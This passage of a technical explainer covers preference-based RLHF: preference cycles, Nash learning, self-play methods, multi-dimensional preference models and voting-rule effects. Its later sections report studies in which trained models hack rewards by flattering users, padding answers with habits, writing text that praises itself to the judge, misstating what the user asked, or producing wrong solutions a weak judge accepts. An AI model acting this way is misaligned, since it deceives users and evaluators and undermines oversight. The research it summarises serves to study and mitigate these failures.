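Developers also can't use the average win rate within a group as a warning sign, because it would stay at one half even if the policy collapsed. Periodically comparing a sample of answers with fixed anchors would show whether the policy is improving, as long as the judge's verdicts can be trusted.

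## What if preferences run in circles or people disagree?

Any set of scores puts answers in a single order from best to worst. The combined preferences of several people may have no such order, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three labelers rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Labeler | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

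Labelers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labelers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a cycle. Preferences like these are called intransitive.

No reward model can reproduce this cycle, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference means a lead of log 2, or 0.69 points. If A leads B and B leads C by that much, A must lead C by 1.39, which predicts that 80% of labelers prefer A to C, but only 33% do. The best fit to all three comparisons gives the answers equal scores, and PAR would then give each a reward of 0.5.

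*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research from 1969 on inconsistent choices by individuals and work from 1954 on inconsistent choices by groups. These findings are a reason to expect cycles, but they don't show how common cycles are in preferences among a language model's answers. A judge comparing answers can also create a cycle by mistake, and a method that preserves cycles would preserve that mistake too.

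### A policy that no other policy beats

Game theory offers a goal that makes sense with or without cycles, which is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a labeler prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. This policy is called the minimax winner or von Neumann winner. It is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player whose policy produces the preferred answer wins, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

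In the three-answer cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C. A policy that mixes the answers can avoid this. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against an opponent that always gives A, the policy's win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b + \tfrac{2}{3}c = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(c - b)$$

This is at least one half only if c ≥ b. The same calculation against B requires a ≥ c, and against C it requires b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if each answer has a probability of one third.

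A minimax winner always exists if policies can mix answers. If one answer beats every other, always giving that answer is a minimax winner. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the minimax winner gives the highest-scoring answer, just as an unrestricted policy trained on the raw score would.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that mixing answers represents a divided population better. In their example, three groups produce a cycle like the one above. If the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each answer one third of the time. If one group shrinks from 33.3% to 30.3% of the population and the others grow equally, the equilibrium gives the three answers 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. An unrestricted policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores would then give the first answer every time, and a small shift in the other direction would make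 it give the second every time.

The example leaves out the KL penalty, which softens this jump. If the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the three fitted scores are only about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. If the starting model gives each answer equally often, the best policy under the raw scores would give the first answer 44% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.005. With PAR's rewards and β = 0.005, it would give the first answer 79% of the time.

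Mixing also isn't always desirable. It suits a request for a joke, where tastes differ. But if experts disagree about a treatment, mixing could give two patients with the same question opposite advice, and an answer explaining the disagreement would serve both better. The minimax winner includes that answer only if it does well in the comparisons.

### Playing against itself

Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy can find an equilibrium by training against itself, which avoids the extra memory and frequent instability of training two policies against each other. If two policies start out identical and update by the same rule, they receive the same rewards and stay identical, so one policy can play both sides. The paper's method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several attempts from the policy and rewards each with the share of the others it beats, as group win rates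 do.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, which can be very different from the final policy. Suppose the policy in the three-answer example gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C then has an expected win rate of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.38 for B, so training shifts the policy towards C. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and once B dominates, A does. The policy can keep circling while its average approaches the equal mixture. Developers usually deploy the last checkpoint, and averaging the weights of several checkpoints doesn't generally average their answer probabilities.

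Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks rather than language models. When one reward function could explain the preferences, SPO needed fewer samples than methods that repeatedly train a reward model. When preferences were randomly flipped, it performed about as well as those methods. When the researchers combined the preferences of several groups into a cycle, SPO consistently found a minimax winner, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behavior. This is good evidence that SPO can handle cycles built into the task, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's training data contain enough cycles to matter.

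### Nash learning and the choice of opponent

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study the game-theoretic goal in this setting, earlier that year. Munos and colleagues then developed a version for language models. They train a preference model that takes two answers together as input, and they add a KL penalty for both players, which ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

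Their algorithm, Nash-MD, deals with the circling problem by changing the opponent. Instead of facing itself, the policy faces a blend of itself and the starting model:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1-w}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{w}$$

With w = 0 this is self-play, and with w = 1 the opponent is always the starting model, as in PAR. For each pair of answers, the policy's reward, including the KL penalty, is

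$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Subtracting one half makes a tie worth zero without a critic. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, w is β times the step size. Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, about 800 updates guarantee a divergence of at most 1 nat. This guarantee applies to the last policy, unlike SPO's. But it assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every answer and that each update is exact, and neither is true of a neural network.

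They tried the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The first row below shows results for ordinary RLHF with a reward model, and the others use the preference model.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (RLHF) | 99.0% | – |
| The policy itself (w = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
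| Blend, w = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, w = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend, w = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The starting model (w = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best blend beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, but Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that their approach is superior. RLHF used a different model of preferences, which may have been better or worse, and the researchers did not tune the settings for each method.

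The last row is more relevant to PAR. The policy trained against the starting model did worst, even when the starting model was the opponent in the test. One likely reason is that it soon won nearly every comparison, whereas a blended opponent improves with the policy. The result doesn't apply directly to PAR, which computes its preferences differently and whose best checkpoints matched those trained on raw scores in Fu and colleagues' study, but it suggests that a fixed, weak opponent can limit how much a policy improves.

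The full set of results contains a cycle. A policy based on the average of past weights beat RLHF in 51.0% of comparisons, RLHF beat self-play in 51.1%, and self-play beat the averaged policy in 51.2%. With margins this small, the cycle could easily be due to chance.

### Self-play with a regression loss

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted self-play to language models without using PPO or GRPO. Their method, known as SPPO, trains in rounds. In each round, the policy writes five answers to a prompt, and a small comparison judge called PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them all. Training keeps the best and worst answers and adjusts each one's probability towards this target:

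$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\Big(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

P̂ is the answer's average win rate against the five samples, and η is the step size. An answer becomes more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons, becomes less likely if it wins fewer, and keeps its probability if it wins exactly half. SPPO gives each answer its own target, whereas DPO only widens the gap between the two answers in a pair and can do so by lowering the worse answer's probability without raising the better one's.

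Three rounds of SPPO, with about 20,000 prompts each, raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 28.5%. The best checkpoint from Wu and colleagues' own repeated DPO runs reached 24.2%, and a public model trained in a similar way reached 26.4%. With Llama-3-8B, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%. Mistral-7B still reached 28.3% when SPPO estimated win rates from two answers instead of five.

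The convergence proof doesn't explain these results. Like SPO's, it applies to the average policy, and it requires a step size proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The experiments used η = 1,000 for three rounds. At that value, the target for an answer with a win rate of 0.6 is 100, which means multiplying its probability by e¹⁰⁰. No training run could reach that, so the learning rate and the number of updates probably determined how far the policy moved.

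The experiments also don't show that allowing for cycles helped, because the DPO and IPO baselines used the same judge as SPPO, PairRM, which can represent cycles. A later paper ran a fairer test by keeping SPPO and changing only the preference model.

### A preference model with several dimensions

Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced the General Preference Model (GPM) to represent cycles without running a judge on every pair of answers. It reads each answer once and turns it into a set of arrows, one on each of k planes. On plane l, it compares answers i and j with this formula, where (p, q) are the coordinates of an arrow's tip:

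$$s_l(i,j) = q_i\,p_j - p_i\,q_j$$

If both arrows have length 1, this is the sine of the angle from j's arrow to i's. The model multiplies each plane's result by a weight λ, adds them up, and uses a sigmoid to turn the sum into a preference.

One plane is enough for the three-answer cycle. If B's arrow is at 0°, A's at 120° and C's at 240°, then A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C is 120° ahead of A. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so with a weight of 0.8, each of these preferences has a probability of σ(0.69), or two-thirds. If all the arrows lie within a half-turn, the answers have an ordinary ranking. For eight answers, the GPM needs eight readings and some simple arithmetic, while an ordinary comparison judge needs 28 calls.

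*General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, uses this model in a variant of GRPO called GPRL. For each plane, GPRL averages an answer's comparisons with the rest of its group and normalizes the averages across the group. It then adds the k results to get the advantage. Normalizing each plane separately keeps a plane with large values from dominating the sum, much like Ichihara and colleagues' solution for multiple rewards. But it also makes a plane of mostly noise count as much as a useful one.

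GPRL also monitors each plane's share of the total variance in these averages. If the shares at step t are α_t and the initial shares are α_0, then

$$D(t) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \alpha_{t,l}\,\log\frac{\alpha_{t,l}}{\alpha_{0,l}}$$

Suppose three planes start with equal shares. If one grows to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the drift is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2. At 70%, 15% and 15%, the drift is 0.28, so the controller cuts the first plane's weight to 0.56, raises the other two to 1.22, and increases the KL coefficient by half. The idea is that a policy exploiting one aspect of the reward, such as length, will show up as growing variance on one plane. But the planes aren't labeled, and a policy could also concentrate on one plane because the prompts require it.

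### Where GPRL's gain comes from

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs, using reward models with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.9% | 40.5% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one plane | 44.2% | 41.1% | 1,738 |
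| GPRL, two planes | 51.9% | 45.9% | 1,671 |
| GPRL, three planes | 56.5% | 48.3% | 1,600 |
| GPRL, six planes | 55.7% | 47.4% | 1,648 |
| GPRL, three planes, shared normalization | 52.3% | 47.9% | 2,104 |
| SPPO, Bradley-Terry reward model | 42.6% | 40.9% | 1,948 |
| SPPO, GPM | 39.5% | 41.6% | 2,385 |

On AlpacaEval, GPRL with three planes beats GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model by 14.6 points, or 7.8 without the correction for length. On MT-Bench, GPRL scores 8.33 and GRPO scores 7.69. The AlpacaEval comparison uses the third epoch, but GRPO peaked earlier, so the gap between the methods' best checkpoints could be smaller. An appendix also lists GRPO's result as 43.2% rather than 41.9%.

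The ability to represent cycles doesn't seem to explain the gain. A single plane can already contain a cycle, as the arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° show, although the paper treats the one-plane version as equivalent to a Bradley-Terry-style scalar reward. That version beat the Bradley-Terry model by only 2.3 points, and adding two more planes raised the score by another 12.3.

Separate advantages for each plane don't explain most of the gain either. With shared normalization, GPRL adds up an answer's results from all the planes and rescales the total. Apart from the drift controller, which stayed on, this amounts to giving each answer a single number, as ordinary GRPO does. It still reached 52.3%, 10.4 points more than the Bradley-Terry run. This weakens the paper's argument that a scalar reward is the wrong kind of signal. The three-plane model may just be better at judging answers, and comparing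 the accuracy of the two reward models on held-out pairs would help test this.

With SPPO, however, the policy trained with the same GPM had a lower length-corrected win rate than the one trained with the Bradley-Terry model (39.5% vs. 42.6%). The same was true with reward models of 2 billion parameters (36.1% vs. 40.0%). In both cases, the policy trained with the GPM wrote longer answers and had the higher uncorrected win rate. A more flexible preference model therefore does not guarantee a better policy, and the training method has a large effect on the result.

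The evidence for the drift controller is mixed. After five epochs, the policy scored 56.5% with the controller and 47.8% without it, so the controller may prevent a late decline. But at the second epoch, the policy scored higher without it, 55.9% to 54.0%. The best score without the controller was less than a point below the best score with it, so stopping early would have worked almost as well, as it did for the raw score in the PAR experiments.

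The controller's reported gain of 3.7 points is also odd given the timing. Without the controller, drift was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, well below the threshold, so the controller should not have acted by then unless drift had briefly been higher.

### A proof that assumes its conclusion

According to the paper's Proposition 2, using several dimensions makes the policy reject answers that exploit only one. The proof compares a balanced answer with an exploit that is better on one dimension and worse on all the others. Under the proposition, the exploit has a lower total advantage if its weighted losses on the other dimensions are greater than its weighted gain on the first.

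The total advantage is the sum of those weighted gains and losses, so the condition and the conclusion are the same statement. Suppose the exploit gains 1.5 on one dimension and loses 0.8 on each of two others, with equal weights. Its total is 0.1 lower, so training favors the balanced answer. If it loses only 0.5 on each, its total is 0.5 higher, so training favors the exploit. The proposition doesn't show which case is more likely.

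The contrast with scalar rewards has a similar problem. The paper assumes the scalar reward scores the exploit higher, then points out that GRPO will favor the exploit. A scalar reward equal to the weighted sum would reject the exploit in exactly the cases where GPRL does.

### Average win rates as votes

People can also disagree without creating a cycle, and which answer has the highest average win rate can then depend on the opponents. Suppose three of five labelers rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and everyone prefers B to C. If each answer faces the other two equally often, B has the highest average win rate, 70% to A's 60%, but if C is removed, A beats B 60% to 40%.

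A's average win rate against the other two answers is 0.6, and B's is (0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.7. B therefore comes first, although most labelers prefer A to B. Without C, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Its result can depend on whether a losing option is on the ballot.

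An answer's preference-based reward depends on which answers it is compared with. If those answers come from a starting model that produces C in a share c of its answers, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, A's expected reward minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5c. B's expected reward is therefore higher than A's whenever C makes up over 20% of the starting model's answers.

A Bradley-Terry reward model has the same property. If both answers in each training pair come from a distribution μ, the best-fitting scores satisfy this equation for every answer i:

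$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j \mu_j\,P(i \succ j)$$

The right side is the answer's average win rate. The left side rises with r_i, so answers with higher average win rates get higher scores. In their 2023 paper *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this link to the Borda count for preferences that depend on information the reward model can't see, such as who the labeler is. If A, B and C appear equally often in the example, the fitted scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time.

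The Borda count differs from the Copeland rule, which picks the answer that beats the most others. Swamy and colleagues liken reward models to the Copeland rule, but that rule would choose A here. Munos and colleagues call the dependence on μ a weakness of reward models, because new answers can require new scores for the old ones. With enough data, a comparison judge avoids this problem, because the share of labelers who prefer A to B doesn't depend on C.

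Switching to a comparison judge isn't enough to change the winner, though. If the policy's reward is its average win rate against a fixed starting model that often writes C, B still gets the highest reward, however accurate the judge is. With self-play, the policy soon stops writing C because C always loses to B, and A then gets a higher reward than B. The minimax winner in this example is the policy that always writes A.

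A isn't obviously the better choice, because two of the five labelers rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. The Borda count can favor a broadly acceptable answer over one that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each answer, instead of a single score, to show such disagreements. A developer could then treat divisive answers differently from those that everyone finds average.

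### How much value can be lost?

Another way to compare these rules is to ask how well off people are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang do this in their 2025 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value, and that the person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big)$$

Here u_i(y) is the value of answer y to person i, between 0 and 1, and s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve to the average value the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 would mean that the trained policy always achieves as much average value as the best allowed policy.

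Comparisons can lead to a poor choice. Let s = 10, and suppose 9% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 91% value A at 0 and B at 0.02. The first group nearly always chooses A. The second group only slightly prefers B, so it chooses B 55% of the time. Overall, B wins 50.04% of comparisons, even though A's average value is 0.09 and B's is 0.018. Choosing B therefore loses about four-fifths of the average value that A would provide.

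Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is about s/2 at worst, or about 5 in this case, and that no method based only on comparisons can guarantee less. For ordinary RLHF and DPO, the worst case is at least about s, even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with s or have no upper bound, depending on which answers people compare. These results favor the game-theoretic objective, but they describe worst cases for perfectly optimized policies.

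They also don't justify preference-based rewards in general. Nash learning's guarantee depends on facing every possible opponent, whereas PAR uses one fixed source of opponents. PAR also takes its probabilities from a single Bradley-Terry model of the whole population, so it ranks B above A whenever that model does.

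## How can a preference-based reward still be exploited?

PAR ranks answers in the same order as the reward model does, so it keeps the reward model's ranking mistakes. For example, if a useful answer scores 1, a flattering but wrong one scores 2, and the reference answer scores 0, the wrong answer leads by 1 point in raw score and by 0.15 under PAR (0.88 against 0.73). PPO still pushes the policy towards flattery under PAR, but less strongly than with raw scores. With two answers per group, GRPO pushes equally hard whether it uses PAR or raw scores.

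In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering. An increasing transformation can't repair such a reward because it leaves the order unchanged, and it can't separate ties either. If a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, they also get the same predicted preference, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to produce the valid proof, which takes more work.

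A high win rate according to the reward model doesn't rule out such errors. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, point out that the highest-scoring of n answers wins n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with the model's ordinary answers when the same scores decide the winner. For 30 answers, that is 97%, however wrong the scores are. They also cite a lower bound on how far any method that picks answers with a flawed reward model can fall short of a better policy:

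$$\text{shortfall} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers, and C grows as the better policy differs more from the starting model. If ε is 0.35 and C is 2, every such method loses at least 0.12 of true reward in some case. Passing the scores through a sigmoid before choosing is another such method, so the bound covers it too.

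### Habits that spread during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* how a reward model's errors build up in a current language model. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. One task was writing a counselor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. Both reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula.

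| Benchmark | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counseling) | Raw score | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval (counseling) | Raw score with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Raw score | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Raw score with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In the runs without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Similar habits appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. In the writing task, the share of reasoning that mentioned the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

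Some of these habits do harm only when they are repeated across answers. A psychologist comparing two replies has little reason to mark one down for opening with "Okay", and a reward computed from one prompt at a time can't measure the repetition. A judge comparing a group of answers can't detect the habit either if they all open the same way.

Giving the reward model more of the conversation didn't stop the policy from exploiting it. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. The policy's performance on the counseling benchmark still rose and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept rising.

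Baldo and colleagues used raw scores, so their experiment doesn't test PAR or any other shaped reward. PAR would probably have weakened the largest incentives, but small ones could remain. If a habit adds half a point to the raw score of a reply that would otherwise score the same as the reference answer, PAR's reward rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

### Penalties written during training

Their remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward as problems appear. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits among the answers that training is reinforcing. It writes at most one new penalty each time. A judge then checks every new answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

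$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

The value of h_j is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5, so an answer that scores 1.2 and shows two habits gets a reward of 0.2. Once no sampled answer shows a habit, its penalty is removed from the list to keep the judge's task manageable.

The counseling run produced 20 penalties. At the end of training, over 90% of the raw-score policy's replies showed at least one of the penalized habits, and its replies averaged more than four each. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. It also scored 0.43 points higher on MindEval at step 200, and the corresponding gain in creative writing was 5.7 points.

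The best checkpoints improved too, which PAR didn't achieve in Fu and colleagues' experiments. However, the results table doesn't show the spread across repeated runs, and three of the five researchers also helped create MindEval. The method can respond to a habit only after it becomes visible, and the judge that applies the penalties can make mistakes.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

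Replacing the reward model with a comparison judge changes which errors the policy can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score for one answer as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

A judge's score for an answer can be modeled as the answer's true quality plus B, the effect of biases such as a preference for length or flattery, plus random noise ε. If the same biases apply when the judge compares two answers, the expected gap between their scores is the difference in true quality plus the difference in B. Any bias that raises both scores equally cancels out.

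*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judges' scores shift considerably with the language of an answer, while their accuracy at choosing between two answers stays fairly stable. One reward model picked the better of two chat answers 98% of the time in English, 97% in Russian and 98% in Italian. Comparing two answers doesn't fully remove the effect of language, since the same model's accuracy on safety questions was 92% in English and 85% in the other two languages.

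A judge's bias doesn't cancel out of a comparison if it favors only one of the answers. If two answers are equally good but the judge gives 1 extra point for a confident tone, the confident answer wins with a probability of 0.73. Training then makes the tone more common. Once every answer in the group sounds confident, the bias no longer affects which one wins. But an equally good answer in a plainer tone would still be more likely to lose, so the policy gains no reward by dropping the confident tone.

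The order of the answers can also bias a judge. Averaging verdicts over both orders, as in Pairwise-RL, removes much of this bias, but a verdict can also depend on what else the judge reads. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers and then replaced one of the answers. The models reversed the order of the two unchanged answers in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer came last and in 14–17% when it came first. When the models separately compared two answers at a time, their preferences formed cycles in 8–11% of cases. Some of the cycles that a flexible preference model can represent may therefore be judging errors.

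### Is comparing easier to mislead than scoring?

Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and each comparison used both orders of the answers. The rewritten answer overtook the original winner in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. Some reversals may not be mistakes, because a clearer style can be a real improvement.

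A second test controlled quality more tightly by pairing answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well and telling the judges to consider nothing else. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of these pairs but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke an instruction, scoring and direct comparison both usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons but had little effect on scoring.

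*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that comparing answers had a large advantage over scoring them. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to real user prompts, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain over random choice each method achieved, with 100% meaning that it always picked the better answer.

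| Study | Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Reversals after a change of style | 9% | 35% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Ties between equally good answers | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Landesberg | Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Landesberg | Share of possible gain achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores in a larger set of answers from the same source, so many answers of different quality tied. The reference labels favored one answer in 3,662 of the tied pairs. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The total gain somewhat overstates how well both methods work because 500 pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of comparing answers also wasn't consistent in stricter tests with four answers per prompt.

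The two studies are more compatible than their headline results suggest. A judge that gives tied scores ignores small differences, which is useful when the differences are only stylistic and harmful when they reflect quality. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found the same problem. The stronger of its two judges ranked outcomes more accurately than the weaker but scored them less accurately, because so many of its scores were at the extremes that half the pairs tied.

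Other evidence suggests that the choice between comparing answers and scoring them separately is partly about calibration. In a test on academic papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing had an advantage because of where the scores fell on the scale, not because it ordered the papers better. The advantage disappeared once each method was judged at its own rate of positive verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work finding that a judge is more easily swayed by length and tone when comparing answers, and more easily fooled by answers written to deceive it when scoring them separately.

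The effect of style on close calls is a particular concern in training because a policy's answers to one prompt are often similar in quality, and GRPO enlarges small differences between them. In Landesberg's test, comparisons were right 94.1% of the time when the true difference was large. When it was small, they were still informative but right only 66.3% of the time.

### Training against a comparison judge

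Tests on fixed answers can't show how a policy might exploit a judge's weaknesses over hundreds of training steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, rewarding each answer by its win rate against the others in its group.

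One of the small judges gave its verdict immediately and agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of test pairs. The other reasoned first and agreed on 94.8%. Despite its high accuracy, the judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold-standard judge, but when Liu and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had learned to write text aimed at the judge, including repeated praise of its own answer and misleading statements about what the user had asked for.

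The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a standard opponent, the small Llama model scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%. An independent AI judge is therefore not always a reliable check on reward hacking, because one strategy can deceive several judges.

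These results show that group win rates don't prevent hacking. Win rates aren't necessarily worse than scores, though, since Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with judges that scored one answer at a time.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

Even a perfect model of people's preferences rewards a wrong answer if people prefer it. Suppose 60% of labelers choose a persuasive but false explanation over a correct one. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts this split accurately scores the false explanation 0.41 points higher. More data of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but the model would still score the false explanation higher.

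*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that training on human feedback could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The result concerns ordinary RLHF, but a preference-based reward computed from the same judgments would favor the same convincing answers.

A model can also exploit a preference-based reward through flattery, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

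In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) made the problem easier to measure by using math problems with known answers, which they kept out of training. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favor, apart from penalties for bad formatting. Although that share could not exceed 1, the first model still exploited the reward by learning to write wrong solutions that the weaker one accepted. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%.

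Adding a critic to argue against each solution before the judge voted kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. In this form of debate, the same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and the critic earned the share of votes that the solution didn't get. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Some of the added stability could come from slower training, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Debate also created a new target for reward hacking. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanation.

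### When rewards compete

Adding another reward can cause hacking even if each reward is reasonable by itself. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain this with a choice between an easy behavior and a hard one. The easy behavior is correct 10% of the time and always earns a bonus for brevity. The hard one is correct 91% of the time and earns the bonus 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point, the easy behavior earns 1.10 points on average and the hard one 1.01.

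Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of GRPO without randomness ends up always choosing the easy behavior, even if it favored the hard one at first. If correctness matters nine times as much as brevity, the easy behavior is worth 0.19 and the hard one 0.83. The proof covers any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives more for meeting one goal than for meeting none. It doesn't cover giving brevity a lower weight, but in experiments this often only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

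Normalizing each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed, doesn't stop the policy from favoring the reward that is easier to earn.

One alternative to adding rewards together is to give the secondary reward only if the answer also earns the primary one. If correctness is primary and brevity is secondary, a short wrong answer earns nothing, while a short correct answer still earns more than a long correct one. Developers who don't know which reward should be primary can train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the policy least, on the assumption that easily exploited rewards produce larger changes. On math problems with a brevity bonus, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% within four attempts when trained with this method, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added. Its answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

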